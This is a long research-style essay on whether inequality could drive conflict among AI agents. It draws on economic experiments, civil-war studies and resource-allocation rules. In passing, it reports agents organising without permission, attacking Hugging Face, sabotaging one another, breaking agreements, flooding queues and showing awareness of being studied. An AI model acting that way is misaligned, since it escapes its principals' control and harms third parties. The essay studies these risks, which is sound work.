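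Other refusals come from a role that the experimenter assigned. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, gave models "dark" personalities and had them play the ultimatum game. They interpret the resulting patterns as regular responses to the prompts, not as signs of real motives. If an agent refuses because its prompt describes a vindictive person, this shows that the model can play that role, which its principal could change at any time.

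Roles also do not guarantee that agents will keep refusing offers. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) gave agents the profiles of real survey respondents and had 300 pairs play ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40% in the first round to 27% in the tenth. Refusals rose to 19% in round seven, then dropped to around 2% by the end, so responders were accepting worse offers at the end than at the beginning. Economists have seen similar patterns in people, but if a grievance were building up, one would expect refusals to keep rising.

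An aversion to unfairness is stable only if it persists when the wording and setting change, and no study of refusals has shown this for language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied a different preference in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, testing how twelve models trade risk against return. The models ranked investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when an option moved to another place in the list or when a clearly worse third option was added. These changes affected the models' choices mainly when two options were almost equally attractive. If attitudes to fairness behave the same way, an agent might reliably refuse a very unfair offer but respond unpredictably to offers close to the lowest it will accept.

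### Unfairness to others

Agents could also enter a conflict because of how someone else was treated. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), one player divided $30 with another while a language model observed. The model could accept the split and collect $10, or give up part of the $10 to eliminate the first player's earnings. Five models and a group of people each judged 60 splits. DeepSeek-V3 punished most often, and frequently rejected unequal splits regardless of their details.

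Envy could explain some of this apparent concern for justice. If the first player kept $25, the observer, with $10, also had less than that player. *Outraged AI* (2025), which tested four models including DeepSeek-V3, concludes that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. If so, making punishment expensive might restrain them less than it would restrain people.

Models can look strongly egalitarian in one task and indifferent to inequality in another. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models and people choose between ways of allocating goods. In one problem, only one option gave everyone the same payoff. People chose it in about a third of their answers, more often than any other option. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models preferred the more efficient allocations, even when the researchers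 made the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs much larger.

### The overwork experiment

In early 2026 the economists Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether bad working conditions change what agents say. They describe the experiment in *Does overwork make agents Marxist*. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. Across 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the economists varied four things independently:

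- The manager either accepted the work quickly or sent it back five or six times without saying what was wrong.
- Pay was equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin toss, or a rule that favoured a system run by a human.
- The manager's tone was either respectful or curt.
- Some agents learned that low performers might be shut down and replaced.

The agents then answered a political survey on a scale of 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The average shift was only about 2% to 5% of the scale. It looks larger when compared with the usual spread of the answers, at up to 0.6 standard deviations for Sonnet. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models did not.

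Neither unequal pay nor rudeness made a big difference to the agents' attitudes. The pay result is the most relevant here, because pay was the part of the experiment that created inequality between the agents, and in one version a coin toss alone determined it. The agents complained because their work was rejected over and over, whether or not anyone else was better paid. News coverage blurred this distinction. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’* (2026), for example, attributes the change in attitudes to mistreatment.

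A smaller follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether the effect could outlast the job. Agents wrote a short note for a future copy of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the work. Those given notes by overworked agents gave more radical answers on average, although the notes rarely mentioned politics. In one published note, Gemini 3 Pro warned its successor about arbitrary rules and having no voice, then advised it to "simply execute the task as given".

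The economists measured opinions and collected tweets and opinion pieces, but did not test whether the agents worked less hard, disobeyed or damaged anything. They say that agents that consider a system unfair might shirk or sabotage their work, and they plan to study this. They also found signs that some agents knew they were in a study.

A model's opinions don't reliably predict its behaviour. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes a test in which someone says that a man who performed surgery is more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did. Claude and GPT-4o both judged this person harshly. When they could then share imaginary money, Claude gave this person nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who had said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave the first person 14 cents and the second 15.

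In Chen's experiments with unequal groups, the agents divided points, which comes closer to measuring behaviour, but they could not act against a richer group.

### Envy and guilt as rewards

Before language models became common, researchers built inequity aversion into learning agents. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used agents that learned by trial and error to maximize their reward, and subtracted the envy and guilt penalties in Fehr and Schmidt's formula from that reward. Because rewards arrived at different times, each agent compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

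Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river, and each agent would rather let others do it. In Harvest, as in Perolat and colleagues' apple game, a patch never recovers once the agents strip it. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

Guilt solved the first problem, because an agent that was ahead of the others could reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produced apples for them to eat. In groups where all five agents felt this penalty, two regularly cleaned. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because punishing an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive to that agent.

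In Harvest, envy was much more useful. Any agent could fine another, which took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. With the α of 5 that worked best, taking 50 points from a richer agent would remove up to 5 × 50 / 4 = 62.5 points of envy in a group of five, far more than the 1 point the sender lost. One envious agent was enough to stop the others from overharvesting. Guilt helped only a little, because the link between an agent's restraint and the gap in rewards was too noisy to learn from.

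In both games, the damage from selfish behaviour came later, while the penalties for inequality came immediately and acted as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, most of the benefit disappeared.

The cooperation had weaknesses. The fines in Harvest wasted a huge amount of the group's reward. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup depended on having enough of them. Hughes and colleagues left open whether agents could evolve inequity aversion without anyone adding it. Later research moved on to language models. Araujo and Uhlig cite a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation in societies of agents varied markedly with the model.

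In a smaller test from the 2018 study, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one of which started with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed the other agent's remaining apples, but it gained none by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish agents did not. Inequality led one agent to harm another in this test only because the researchers had penalized the envious agents for being behind.

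### Does it matter whether agents feel anything?

One objection is that none of these agents has a grievance. Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that their agents may be playing a role, adopting a persona that fits a story about dull and thankless work. If so, the survey answers reflect how people write about bad jobs and are not evidence of resentment in a machine.

They reply that a persona can matter without being real if it affects decisions, for example when an agent assesses an insurance claim or a job application. The apple experiment supports this, because its agents were small neural networks that presumably felt no bitterness, yet they still destroyed a richer neighbour's apples. If an agent sabotages a server, the server is out of use whether or not the agent has the moral standing to be wronged.

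The reply is right about what could cause a conflict, but it doesn't show that current agents would start one. Unlike a cheated worker, who remembers it in the next job and knows whom to blame, a language-model agent keeps only what its notes, instructions and training contain. A slight change to these can remove the reaction. In Masumori and Ikegami's small experiment, for example, GPT-4o attacked far less often when its instructions mentioned a game. Even a brief reaction can do harm, as the sabotage among Anthropic's three agents did.

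Resentment could set groups of machines against each other only if many agents reacted the same way to the same treatment and blamed the same opponent. Copies of one model might do this more readily than people, since they tend to respond alike, and shared notes could spread a complaint among them. This is conjecture, and scholars dispute how much grievance explains civil wars even among people.

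Developers may have more influence over how agents react to unequal treatment than the agents' experiences do. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. If the same method works for fairness, a company could train its agents to accept any profitable deal, or to refuse poor ones so that others learn to offer more. Two agents trained to refuse poor deals could end up in the deadlock over fairness that Stastny and colleagues studied, even if neither felt any resentment.

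## How far does the comparison with unequal human societies hold?

People can resent unequal treatment, but political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about whether that resentment causes civil wars. The debate is relevant to machines because the idea that inequality might lead to conflict between groups of AI agents is based largely on human history. *Conflict*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, calls the study of human conflict a valuable lens for thinking about competition between AI systems.

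### Grievance and opportunity

In his 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*, Ted Robert Gurr argued that political violence starts with relative deprivation, the gap people perceive between what they believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. This differs from poverty. In *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr (2011) points out that the protesters against globalisation were mainly young people in rich countries who benefited from it. In his account, discontent leads to rebellion only if people also believe that action is justified and useful, and are organised well enough to stand up to the government.

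Critics such as Fearon and Laitin (2003) accept that grievances often motivate rebels, but argue that discontent is too widespread, compared with civil war, to predict where war will break out. Small numbers of rebels can sustain an insurgency in the right conditions, so a war may need only a few people with intense grievances.

*Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) compares the two explanations using data on 161 countries and 79 civil wars between 1960 and 1999. It divides those years into five-year periods and compares the periods in which a war began with those that stayed peaceful.

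| Average | Peaceful periods | Periods in which a war began |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of income | 0.406 | 0.410 |
| Gini coefficient of land ownership | 0.641 | 0.631 |
| Income per person | $4,219 | $1,645 |
| Boys in secondary school | 44% | 30% |
| Countries with an earlier war since 1945 | 19% | 54% |

Inequality between individuals was almost the same in both groups, and it remained statistically insignificant when Collier and Hoeffler controlled for other factors. Income and schooling differed a lot. They interpret this as evidence for the role of opportunity, because people give up less income by joining a rebel army when they can earn little elsewhere. In the Russian civil war, for example, soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer, when the recruits, mostly peasants, had a harvest to bring in, as in winter.

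Collier and Hoeffler acknowledge that low income could also be a grievance, so their data can't cleanly separate the two explanations. *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics* objects that Collier and Hoeffler try to determine rebels' motives without studying any rebels. Collier and his colleagues (2009) later moved further from motives and asked mainly what makes a rebellion feasible.

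### Inequality between groups

The Gini coefficient measures inequality between individuals, but organised groups fight civil wars. Suppose half the people in a country earn 1 and the other half earn 3. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 no matter who earns what. If the country has two ethnic groups and each contains as many rich people as poor, both groups average 2. If all the poor belong to one group and all the rich to the other, the groups average 1 and 3, and the poor have a common complaint and an obvious opponent. The development economist Frances Stewart calls a gap between culturally defined groups a horizontal inequality. The gap may be in wealth, political power, social position or cultural status.

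Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, measured such gaps worldwide. They combined maps of where ethnic groups live with a grid of local economic output in 1990, then calculated output per person in each group's territory. They counted a conflict if a rebel organisation fought partly in an ethnic group's name and a significant number of that group's members took part. The data cover 1991 to 2005 and include 6,438 group-years (one group observed for one year) and 52 outbreaks of conflict.

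If *g* is a group's income per person and *G* is the national average, their main measure of inequality is:

[ln(*g* / *G*)]²

This measure is zero for a group with average income, and is the same for a group with half the average as for one with twice the average. In the model that also includes political exclusion, its coefficient is 1.73, which implies that a group with half the average income has about 2.3 times the odds of conflict of a group at the average, and a group with a third of the average has about 8 times the odds. Having no share in the national government multiplies the odds by another 3.2. These factors apply to a small risk, since a conflict began in only about 1% of the group-years in that model.

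The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Cederman and colleagues extended the sample back to 1946, the coefficient fell to 0.66, and the odds ratio for a group with a third of the average income fell from 8 to about 2.2. A map of wealth in 1990 probably describes the earlier decades less well, which may explain some of the drop.

*Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) compared whole countries to test gaps between groups directly against the Gini coefficient. The coefficient had no detectable effect on civil wars in general, although higher values were associated with more non-ethnic wars. The risk of civil war was higher in countries with a very poor ethnic group, or with a large one that faced political discrimination. Going from a very low to a very high value on either group measure roughly doubled the risk of a major civil war.

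They also used the data up to 1999 to forecast the next decade, when civil war broke out in 26 of the 130 countries. A model with the group measures predicted only 8 of these outbreaks, with 9 false alarms, and a model with the individual measures predicted 4, with 10 false alarms.

These two studies share two authors and much of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also disagree about rich groups. The study that compared groups found that rich ones, like poor ones, fought more often, perhaps because they felt they were subsidising everyone else, as in Slovenia and Croatia. Buhaug and colleagues, who compared countries, found little sign of this pattern, and their estimate for poor groups shrank when they removed a few very unequal countries.

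Neither study measured grievances. Cederman and colleagues assume that people compare their group with others, resent the difference, and then organise through the networks they already have. Huber and Mayoral, in *Inequality, Ethnicity and Civil Conflict*, note that earlier research had found no robust link between economic inequality in general and civil conflict, and examine how ethnic identity affects it. Some economists expect inequality within an ethnic group to matter more than inequality between groups, because the group's rich members can fund a war and its poor members will fight for low pay.

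### Why grouping matters

Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a measure of polarisation in 1994 that takes account of how a population divides into groups. Let π be a group's share of the population and *y* what each of its members holds. Leaving out a scaling constant, polarisation is:

P = sum over all ordered pairs of groups of πᵢ^(1 + α) × πⱼ × |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|

The distance |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| represents how alienated members of one group feel from the other. The extra factor πᵢ^α represents people's identification with their own group, which is assumed to be stronger in larger groups. The parameter α can range from 0 to 1.6. When α is 0, group size gets no extra weight, and polarisation ranks populations of equal average wealth in the same order as the Gini coefficient.

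Suppose four equally large groups of agents hold 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours of computing time per agent, and α is 1. Each group's share is 1/4, so every pair has a weight of (1/4)² × 1/4 = 1/64. The distances between groups add up to 20 when each pair counts in both directions, so polarisation is 20/64, or 0.31. The Gini coefficient is 0.42.

Now the two poorest groups merge and share their hours, and so do the two richest. Half the agents then have 0.5 hours each, and the other half have 2.5. The weight is (1/2)² × 1/2 = 1/8 and the distances add up to 4, so polarisation rises to 0.50 while the Gini coefficient falls to 0.33. The agents are more equal, but they are now split into two large blocs. Polarisation rises in this example only if α is above about 0.32.

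Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, used data from 21 countries to show that ranking countries by polarisation and by inequality can often give different results. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, found that ethnic polarisation is significantly correlated with conflict. A companion paper by Esteban and colleagues adds that polarisation matters more when the winning group gains a "public" prize, such as political power, that all its members enjoy.

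Collier and Hoeffler found almost no difference in polarisation between peaceful periods (0.077) and those in which a war began (0.076). But they set the distance between any two ethnic groups to 1, so their measure depended only on the sizes of the groups and couldn't reflect whether one group was much poorer than the others.

### Do AI agents meet the same conditions?

If the account by Cederman and colleagues is right, inequality between groups becomes dangerous when people identify with their group, know about the inequality, feel entitled to more and are able to organise. It is more dangerous when the state also excludes them.

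AI agents take sides easily, but their loyalty is also easy to change. In Chen's experiments, favouritism in most models depended on what they had just seen their group do. An ethnic identity is usually much harder to change. Agents also have several possible loyalties. Ana's agent may run on the same model as Ben's but share an owner with agents that run on quite different models, and the experiments so far don't show which tie would influence it more.

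Whether agents notice a gap depends on the information they receive. In Chen's experiments, poorer agents favoured their own group more than richer agents did, but only when all the agents could see the wealth figures. People are selective about whom they compare themselves with. Walker and Smith note in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research* that most working women compare themselves with other working women rather than with their male colleagues, so even a large gap may cause little discontent. Agents are not known to have a similar habit. They may compare themselves with whoever appears in their instructions and notes, which in an ordinary market would seldom show that the other side runs on a better model.

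There is very little evidence that agents feel entitled to more. Unequal pay hardly changed their attitudes in the overwork experiment, and most of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games would have accepted lower shares than people typically do. But an assigned task can create something similar to Gurr's gap. The task sets a fixed expectation, and an agent that can't get the computing time to finish falls short of it, whether or not it believes it deserves the time. Most of the agents that sought help from one another in July 2026 were stuck on their tasks. This resembles frustration more than envy, since no richer group was involved.

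Agents can already organise. OpenAI's agents did so without permission, and Anthropic's pricing agents needed only a private channel to do it. Human rebels have to overcome the free-rider problem, in which each person would rather let others take the risks. Cederman and colleagues think that scholars may exaggerate this problem, because civilians who stay out of the fighting are often no safer than those who join it. The problem may be even smaller for agents, since some gave up their own attempts at OpenAI's test so that they could gather information for the rest.

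If Collier and Hoeffler are right, this ability to organise should cause more concern than any sense of grievance. An agent has no livelihood to lose, so it gives up only the work it would otherwise have done when it joins a rebellion. Fearon and Laitin argue that a small number of committed rebels is enough. If so, it matters less that most of OpenAI's agents never joined the attack.

The last condition, a state that excludes some groups, has no clear counterpart among AI agents. Companies that run markets and computers for agents might play a similar role by denying some agents access, but no experiment has shown that agents respond to this as excluded people do. Agents in general, rich or poor, have no say in how their owners use them.

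The civil wars in these datasets are fights between rebels and a government. Cederman and colleagues left out groups that dominated their governments, because such groups can't rebel against themselves. The nearest equivalent among machines would be agents turning against the company that runs them, rather than two groups of agents fighting each other. A poor ethnic group's war of secession is therefore uncertain evidence about what a poor group of agents would do to a rich one.

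### Where machines differ from people

Several differences should make conflict between machines less likely. A principal can change an agent's goal between tasks, whereas a government can't instruct an aggrieved minority to want less. Agents have no bodies to feed, so one that runs short of computing time misses a deadline rather than going hungry. Some agents in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation attacked when they were about to run out of energy, but the researchers had written the need for energy into the rules.

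An owner can also correct an inequality more easily than a state can. Gurr reports that governments that respond to discontent with reform seldom face rebellion. But reform is difficult because people in power are reluctant to give up their advantages. If one firm owns both groups of agents, it can move computing time from one to the other without losing anything, or switch off both. If the groups have different owners, the richer owner may be as reluctant as any government.

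An owner can restore a deleted agent from a backup copy, so a fight between agents may destroy little of value. But this could also make fighting more likely, because the prospect of heavy damage is a reason to avoid it. In Fearon's model, if fighting did 1 unit of damage to each side instead of 10, the bargaining range would shrink from 20 units to 2, and even a small misjudgement of the other side's strength could then prevent agreement.

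Because agents are easy to copy, the balance between groups can also change quickly. Suppose one group has 100 agents with 2.5 hours of computing time each, and another has 900 agents with 0.5 hours each. With α at 1, polarisation is 0.18. If the owner of the smaller group copies its agents until there are 900, and has enough computing time to give each one 2.5 hours, polarisation rises to 0.50. The copying might take minutes, whereas a human population growing by 2% a year would need about 110 years to increase ninefold.

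Agents that respond identically could make conflict rarer but larger. Suppose a certain provocation has a 1% chance of making an agent retaliate. If 1,000 agents decide independently, each provocation will typically make about 10 of them retaliate, and the rest may restrain them. If all 1,000 are copies that always react identically, none will retaliate 99% of the time, and all of them will the other 1%. The average number that retaliate is 10 in both cases. An owner who had seen the copies ignore the provocation fifty times could easily conclude that they were safe.

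The agents' speed makes the owner's control less useful, because someone has to notice a dispute before they can reallocate resources or switch anything off. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent gave the others six minutes to act, which leaves a person little time to read the messages and decide what to do.

### Whose conflict is it?

One could object that machines don't have conflicts of their own. If Ana's agents attack Ben's, the conflict is between Ana and Ben, and the agents are their weapons. On this view, research on human conflict applies to the owners, and it is a mistake to look for identity or resentment in their software.

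This describes some cases well, but agents can also fight when their owners have no quarrel. The three copies of Claude sabotaged one another because they had incompatible orders, not because their owners were in dispute. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the two companies had no dispute. Someone who looked only at the owners' interests would not have predicted either event. Both events show that agents can start a conflict by themselves, but inequality caused neither, so they don't show that a gap between groups would lead agents to start one.

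The human research applies most directly to inequality between people in their access to agents. If agents worked badly in the language of a poor ethnic minority, its members could fall further behind the rest of the country, which would be a horizontal inequality in Stewart's original sense. In the main model by Cederman and colleagues, a group whose income falls from half of the national average to a third has about 3.5 times its previous odds of conflict. The estimate from the sample that begins in 1946 gives a figure of about 1.6 times. Both figures come from correlations, so they may overstate how much the fall in income would itself contribute to a war.

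## What would make dealings between agents fairer, and would it prevent conflict?

The operator of a shared computer can't easily change how capable each agent is, but it can choose how to divide computing time among them. Engineers worked on this problem long before AI agents, because ordinary programs also compete for processors and network links. Other proposals are meant to narrow the gap between agents, or to settle their disputes before any of them resorts to force.

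### Rules for sharing

The simplest rule gives every agent the same amount. If three agents share 90 hours of computing time, each gets 30, even if one of them needs only 10. Max-min fairness avoids this waste by making the smallest share as large as its owner can use, then the next smallest, and so on. The agent that needs 10 hours gets 10, and the other two get 40 each. If the agent that needs 10 overstated its needs, it would only get hours it can't use.

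Equal shares can also be inefficient when one user takes up more of the system than the others. Suppose two network links each carry 10 megabits per second. One agent sends data across both links, and two others each use a different one of the links. Max-min fairness gives all three a rate of 5, for a total of 15. Proportional fairness instead maximises the product of the three rates, just as Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of two sides' gains. If the first agent gets *x*, the product is *x*(10 − *x*)², which is largest when *x* is 3.33. The other two then get 6.67 each, so the total rises to 16.67, but the agent that needs both links gets less than it would under max-min fairness. *Parking lot topology*, a mailing-list post on internet traffic, uses this case to compare the two rules.

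Most computing jobs need several resources at once. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule for dividing these resources among users. A user's dominant resource is the one it takes the largest fraction of, and the rule gives every user the same fraction of its dominant resource.

Suppose Ana and Ben share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Each of Ben's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so his is processors. If Ana runs *a* tasks and Ben runs *b*, the rule requires:

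2*a* / 9 = *b* / 3

So Ana runs one and a half times as many tasks as Ben. The 9 processors run out when she has 3 tasks and he has 2. Ana then holds 12 of the 18 GB and Ben holds 6 of the 9 processors, so each has a two-thirds share. The remaining 4 GB goes unused because no processors are left. If each had received half the machine, Ana could have run only 2 whole tasks and Ben 1.

A scheduler can reach this result by always giving the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share. Ana goes first and reaches 22%. Ben then reaches 33%, Ana 44%, Ben 67% and finally Ana 67%.

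The calculation treats the system as one big computer. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, show that this can fail when the same resources are split between two machines, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. Ana can now run only two tasks, because the first machine has too few processors and the second has too little memory. Their version of the rule equalises dominant shares across the whole pool but accounts for what fits on each machine.

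### Lies and copies

People cheated such systems well before they had agents. Slides by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, give two examples. At one cloud provider, users found that one type of job had a low limit, so they disguised those jobs as another type. A search company gave dedicated machines to anyone who kept them busy enough, so users ran pointless loops to qualify.

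Under dominant resource fairness, users can't get more by lying about what their tasks need, but Ana can still gain by opening a second account. If she splits her tasks between two accounts, the rule equalises three dominant shares instead of two. Counting fractions of tasks, she then runs about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and Ben runs about 1.4 instead of 2.

The other rules have the same weakness. In the network example, using two connections would raise the first agent's total from 3.33 to 5 under proportional fairness, and from 5 to 6.67 under max-min fairness. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the general result for equal shares: someone who owns *m* of the *N* agents gets *m*/*N* of the resource. If Ana runs a hundred agents and Ben runs one, she gets about 99%. This is little more than arithmetic, but it applies to any system that gives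 agents equal shares without checking who owns them.

Serving requests in the order they arrive is no better. In Fernandez's example, one agent asks slightly earlier than another and uses up all the capacity. Each decision follows the rule, but the second agent gets nothing. The rule also encourages agents to flood a queue with requests, as Anthropic's agents did.

Copying stops being worthwhile if each copy costs enough. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) considers a reward of 10 shared equally among all registered identities. Suppose the other players have three identities in total, and each identity costs 0.1 to create. A player with one identity gets 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and a player with two gets 3.8. The best choice is 14 identities, which yield about 6.8 after costs. A second identity would be unprofitable only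 if each one cost more than 1.5, and honest players would have to pay that too.

Another defence is to shrink the total reward as more identities join. For example, if each new identity halved the payment per identity, a player who registered twice would get two payments of half the size and gain nothing. But four honest players would then receive 1.25 each from a reward of 10, so half of it would go to waste.

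The more direct solution is to divide the resource among owners instead of agents. Fernandez shows that a fixed quota for each owner removes the gain from adding copies, as long as the operator knows who owns each agent, which is difficult online. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, evidence that an account belongs to a unique person. BrightID relies on a user's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the iris. Neither prevents a rich user from paying other people to lend their identities. Equal quotas would also give a hospital no more than a hobbyist, so an operator would probably need different quotas for different kinds of owner, and would have to justify the differences.

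### Auctions with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues describe an auction, based on Dworkin's envy test, in which agents with equal budgets would bid for computing power, data, tools or priority in a queue. The system would issue new credits from time to time, and an agent might need its user's approval for a large bid. An auction, unlike a quota, lets people spend more on what matters most to them.

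The auction's main weakness is that equal money doesn't make agents equally skilled at spending it, as the camera auction showed. A better agent can predict prices, save credits for when they are worth most and get more out of whatever it buys. The auction also ignores people who have no agent or do not want one to bid for them, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

Skilled agents can also gain by lying. Ghodsi and colleagues compare their rule with a market in which every user starts with an equal share of every resource and can then trade. In the example with 9 processors and 18 GB, trading would leave no processor or memory idle, and Ana would run about 4.1 tasks and Ben about 1.6. If Ben falsely claimed that each of his tasks needed 2 GB, he could run 1.8 tasks, and Ana could run only 3.6. With many more users, each would have less influence on prices and less to gain from lying.

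The format of an auction can reduce the role of skill. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, because your bid decides whether you win but not what you pay. Ben's slow agent could bid 80 credits at any time before the deadline and pay 60, so it would no longer lose the camera by missing the last seconds of bidding. It would still have to know how much Ben wanted the camera and what else he might need the credits for.

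Fake identities can defeat even this format when buyers want combinations of items. Suppose two time slots are for sale. Ana would pay 100 credits for the pair and has no use for just one, while Ben would pay 80 for the pair. If both bid honestly, Ana wins. But if Ben registers two agents and each bids 100 for a single slot, together they outbid her. In the standard version of the auction for combinations, each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders. With or without either one of Ben's agents, the best total value for the other bidders is 100, so neither agent appears to have caused a loss and Ben pays nothing. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a proof that no auction for combinations can be safe from false identities and also always efficient. Where agents have equal budgets, each false identity would also bring another budget.

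Equal-budget auctions for AI agents are still at an early stage. Tomašev and colleagues mention proof-of-concept studies with positive results, provided the agents can judge what they will need later. They also mention a design for an auction platform called Agent Exchange.

### Basic agents, matched agents and open tools

A government could make the agents themselves less unequal instead of dividing resources more carefully. Sharp and colleagues discuss guaranteeing everyone a good enough agent, or "universal basic agency". The idea treats access to agents as what Rawls called a primary good, something useful to people whatever they want from life. The state could run a public agent or pay for people to use private ones.

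People would most need a basic agent if they came to settle everyday conflicts through their agents. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* presents a hopeful vision of such a system. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can resolve problems such as noise or pollution by bargaining, as long as bargaining is cheap enough. Someone without an agent would have little say in this system, and someone with a basic agent might still lose out. A reader of the essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog objected that contracts for everything could favour the rich, because they would have better agents.

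Giving everyone a basic agent also has drawbacks besides the expense of running it. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock the public in and weaken competition, which might make inequality worse. Governments also have a mixed record of running digital services. Capping the most powerful agents instead could hold back innovation, and redistributing computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone. Taiwan's digital public infrastructure is an encouraging precedent, but it did not have to supply agents that compete with one another, and a public agent that fills in forms well could still negotiate poorly.

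Marketplaces could also match buyers and sellers of roughly equal skill, as chess tournaments do with ratings, or at least warn the weaker side. To do this, they could use information from agents' credentials and identification. Tomašev and colleagues describe verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates that a trusted issuer signs and anyone can check. Such a certificate could state an agent's tested skills or computing power. Pattison and colleagues cite work by Chan and others on how agents could identify themselves to websites.

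Matching by ability could exclude weak agents from good deals. In Liang and Xu's experiment, GPT-5-mini got about 35% of the gains when it bought from GPT-5.2. At that rate, a weak buyer would get about $14 of the $40 to be divided in a bike deal, which is better than losing the only seller. Strong agents could also pretend to be weak to find easier partners. The certificate would have to measure bargaining skill, since Qwen3-Max sold on poor terms despite its general ability. No experiment has tested whether matching leaves the weaker side better off.

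Open standards have come much further. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives them a common way to connect to each other. If every agent can use the same tools, a company has less power to reserve the useful ones for its own agents. But a standard connection doesn't help an agent that a website blocks. Pattison and colleagues therefore want a presumption that people may send an agent wherever they may go themselves. Platforms would have to disclose which agents they restrict and could restrict them only to address real risks, and agents would have to identify themselves.

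Platforms would bear much of the cost of agents' access. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may produce 20 times as much traffic as a person, and agents don't look at advertisements. The law is unsettled, but in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a US court is moving towards requiring agents to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a draft bill on agents' access. Even if the bill became law, a better agent would still get more out of the same tools.

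It is hard to say which of these steps would help most until someone measures the gaps between agents. Sharp and colleagues would then ask the public, for example through citizens' assemblies, which gaps are unacceptable. The rest of their research agenda covers technical standards, public services, and legal remedies for people whom a better agent has disadvantaged. They also note that acting early means acting on little evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear, the inequality may be hard to reverse.

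### Settling disputes

Even with a fair rule, agents can disagree about whether someone broke it. In markets, people usually handle this with some combination of reputation, judges and contracts.

Reputation discourages cheating because agents known to cheat get less business later. Tomašev and colleagues describe a system in which a marketplace would give a seller's agent a signed credential for each completed sale. Later buyers could check these credentials before dealing with the agent. A regulator could revoke the credentials of an agent that broke the rules and exclude it from the network.

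Reputation deters cheating only if an agent can't easily start again under a new name. If an agent can gain 30 credits by breaking an agreement, and a good reputation is worth 5 credits per deal, it does better by staying honest when it expects more than six further deals. But if it can buy a new identity with an equally good record for 10 credits, cheating never costs it more than 10. Buyers could protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer, but this would favour agents with a long record over equally honest new ones.

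A neutral arbiter can decide disputes that reputation doesn't prevent. Human judges would be too slow for most disputes between agents, so Tomašev and colleagues expect "oversight agents", backed by law, to do much of the judging. An arbiter needs the power to act. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, agents complained to management, which never acted, and they kept breaking agreements. An arbiter also needs to be independent, which may be difficult if it runs on the same model as one of the parties or belongs to the same company.

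A binding agreement removes the need to trust the other side. Two agents could use a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it automatically when the conditions are met. In the earlier example of a group whose rival was about to grow stronger, the rival's promise of 35 units of computing power per round was worthless because the rival could later break it. If both groups rented their computers from the same provider, that provider could transfer the units each round without asking the rival again.

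However, binding commitments can also help one side exploit the other. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that such commitments can make extra identities profitable in markets where copying an agent would otherwise gain nothing. Suppose two agents sell the same good, the price falls as they sell more, and each earns 111 credits. One owner then replaces its agent with two that are bound to compete independently, even against each other. Each of the three agents now earns 62.5 credits, so that owner earns 125 in total and its rival loses almost half its income. The owner gains because its two agents together sell more than one would, and the rival responds by selling less.

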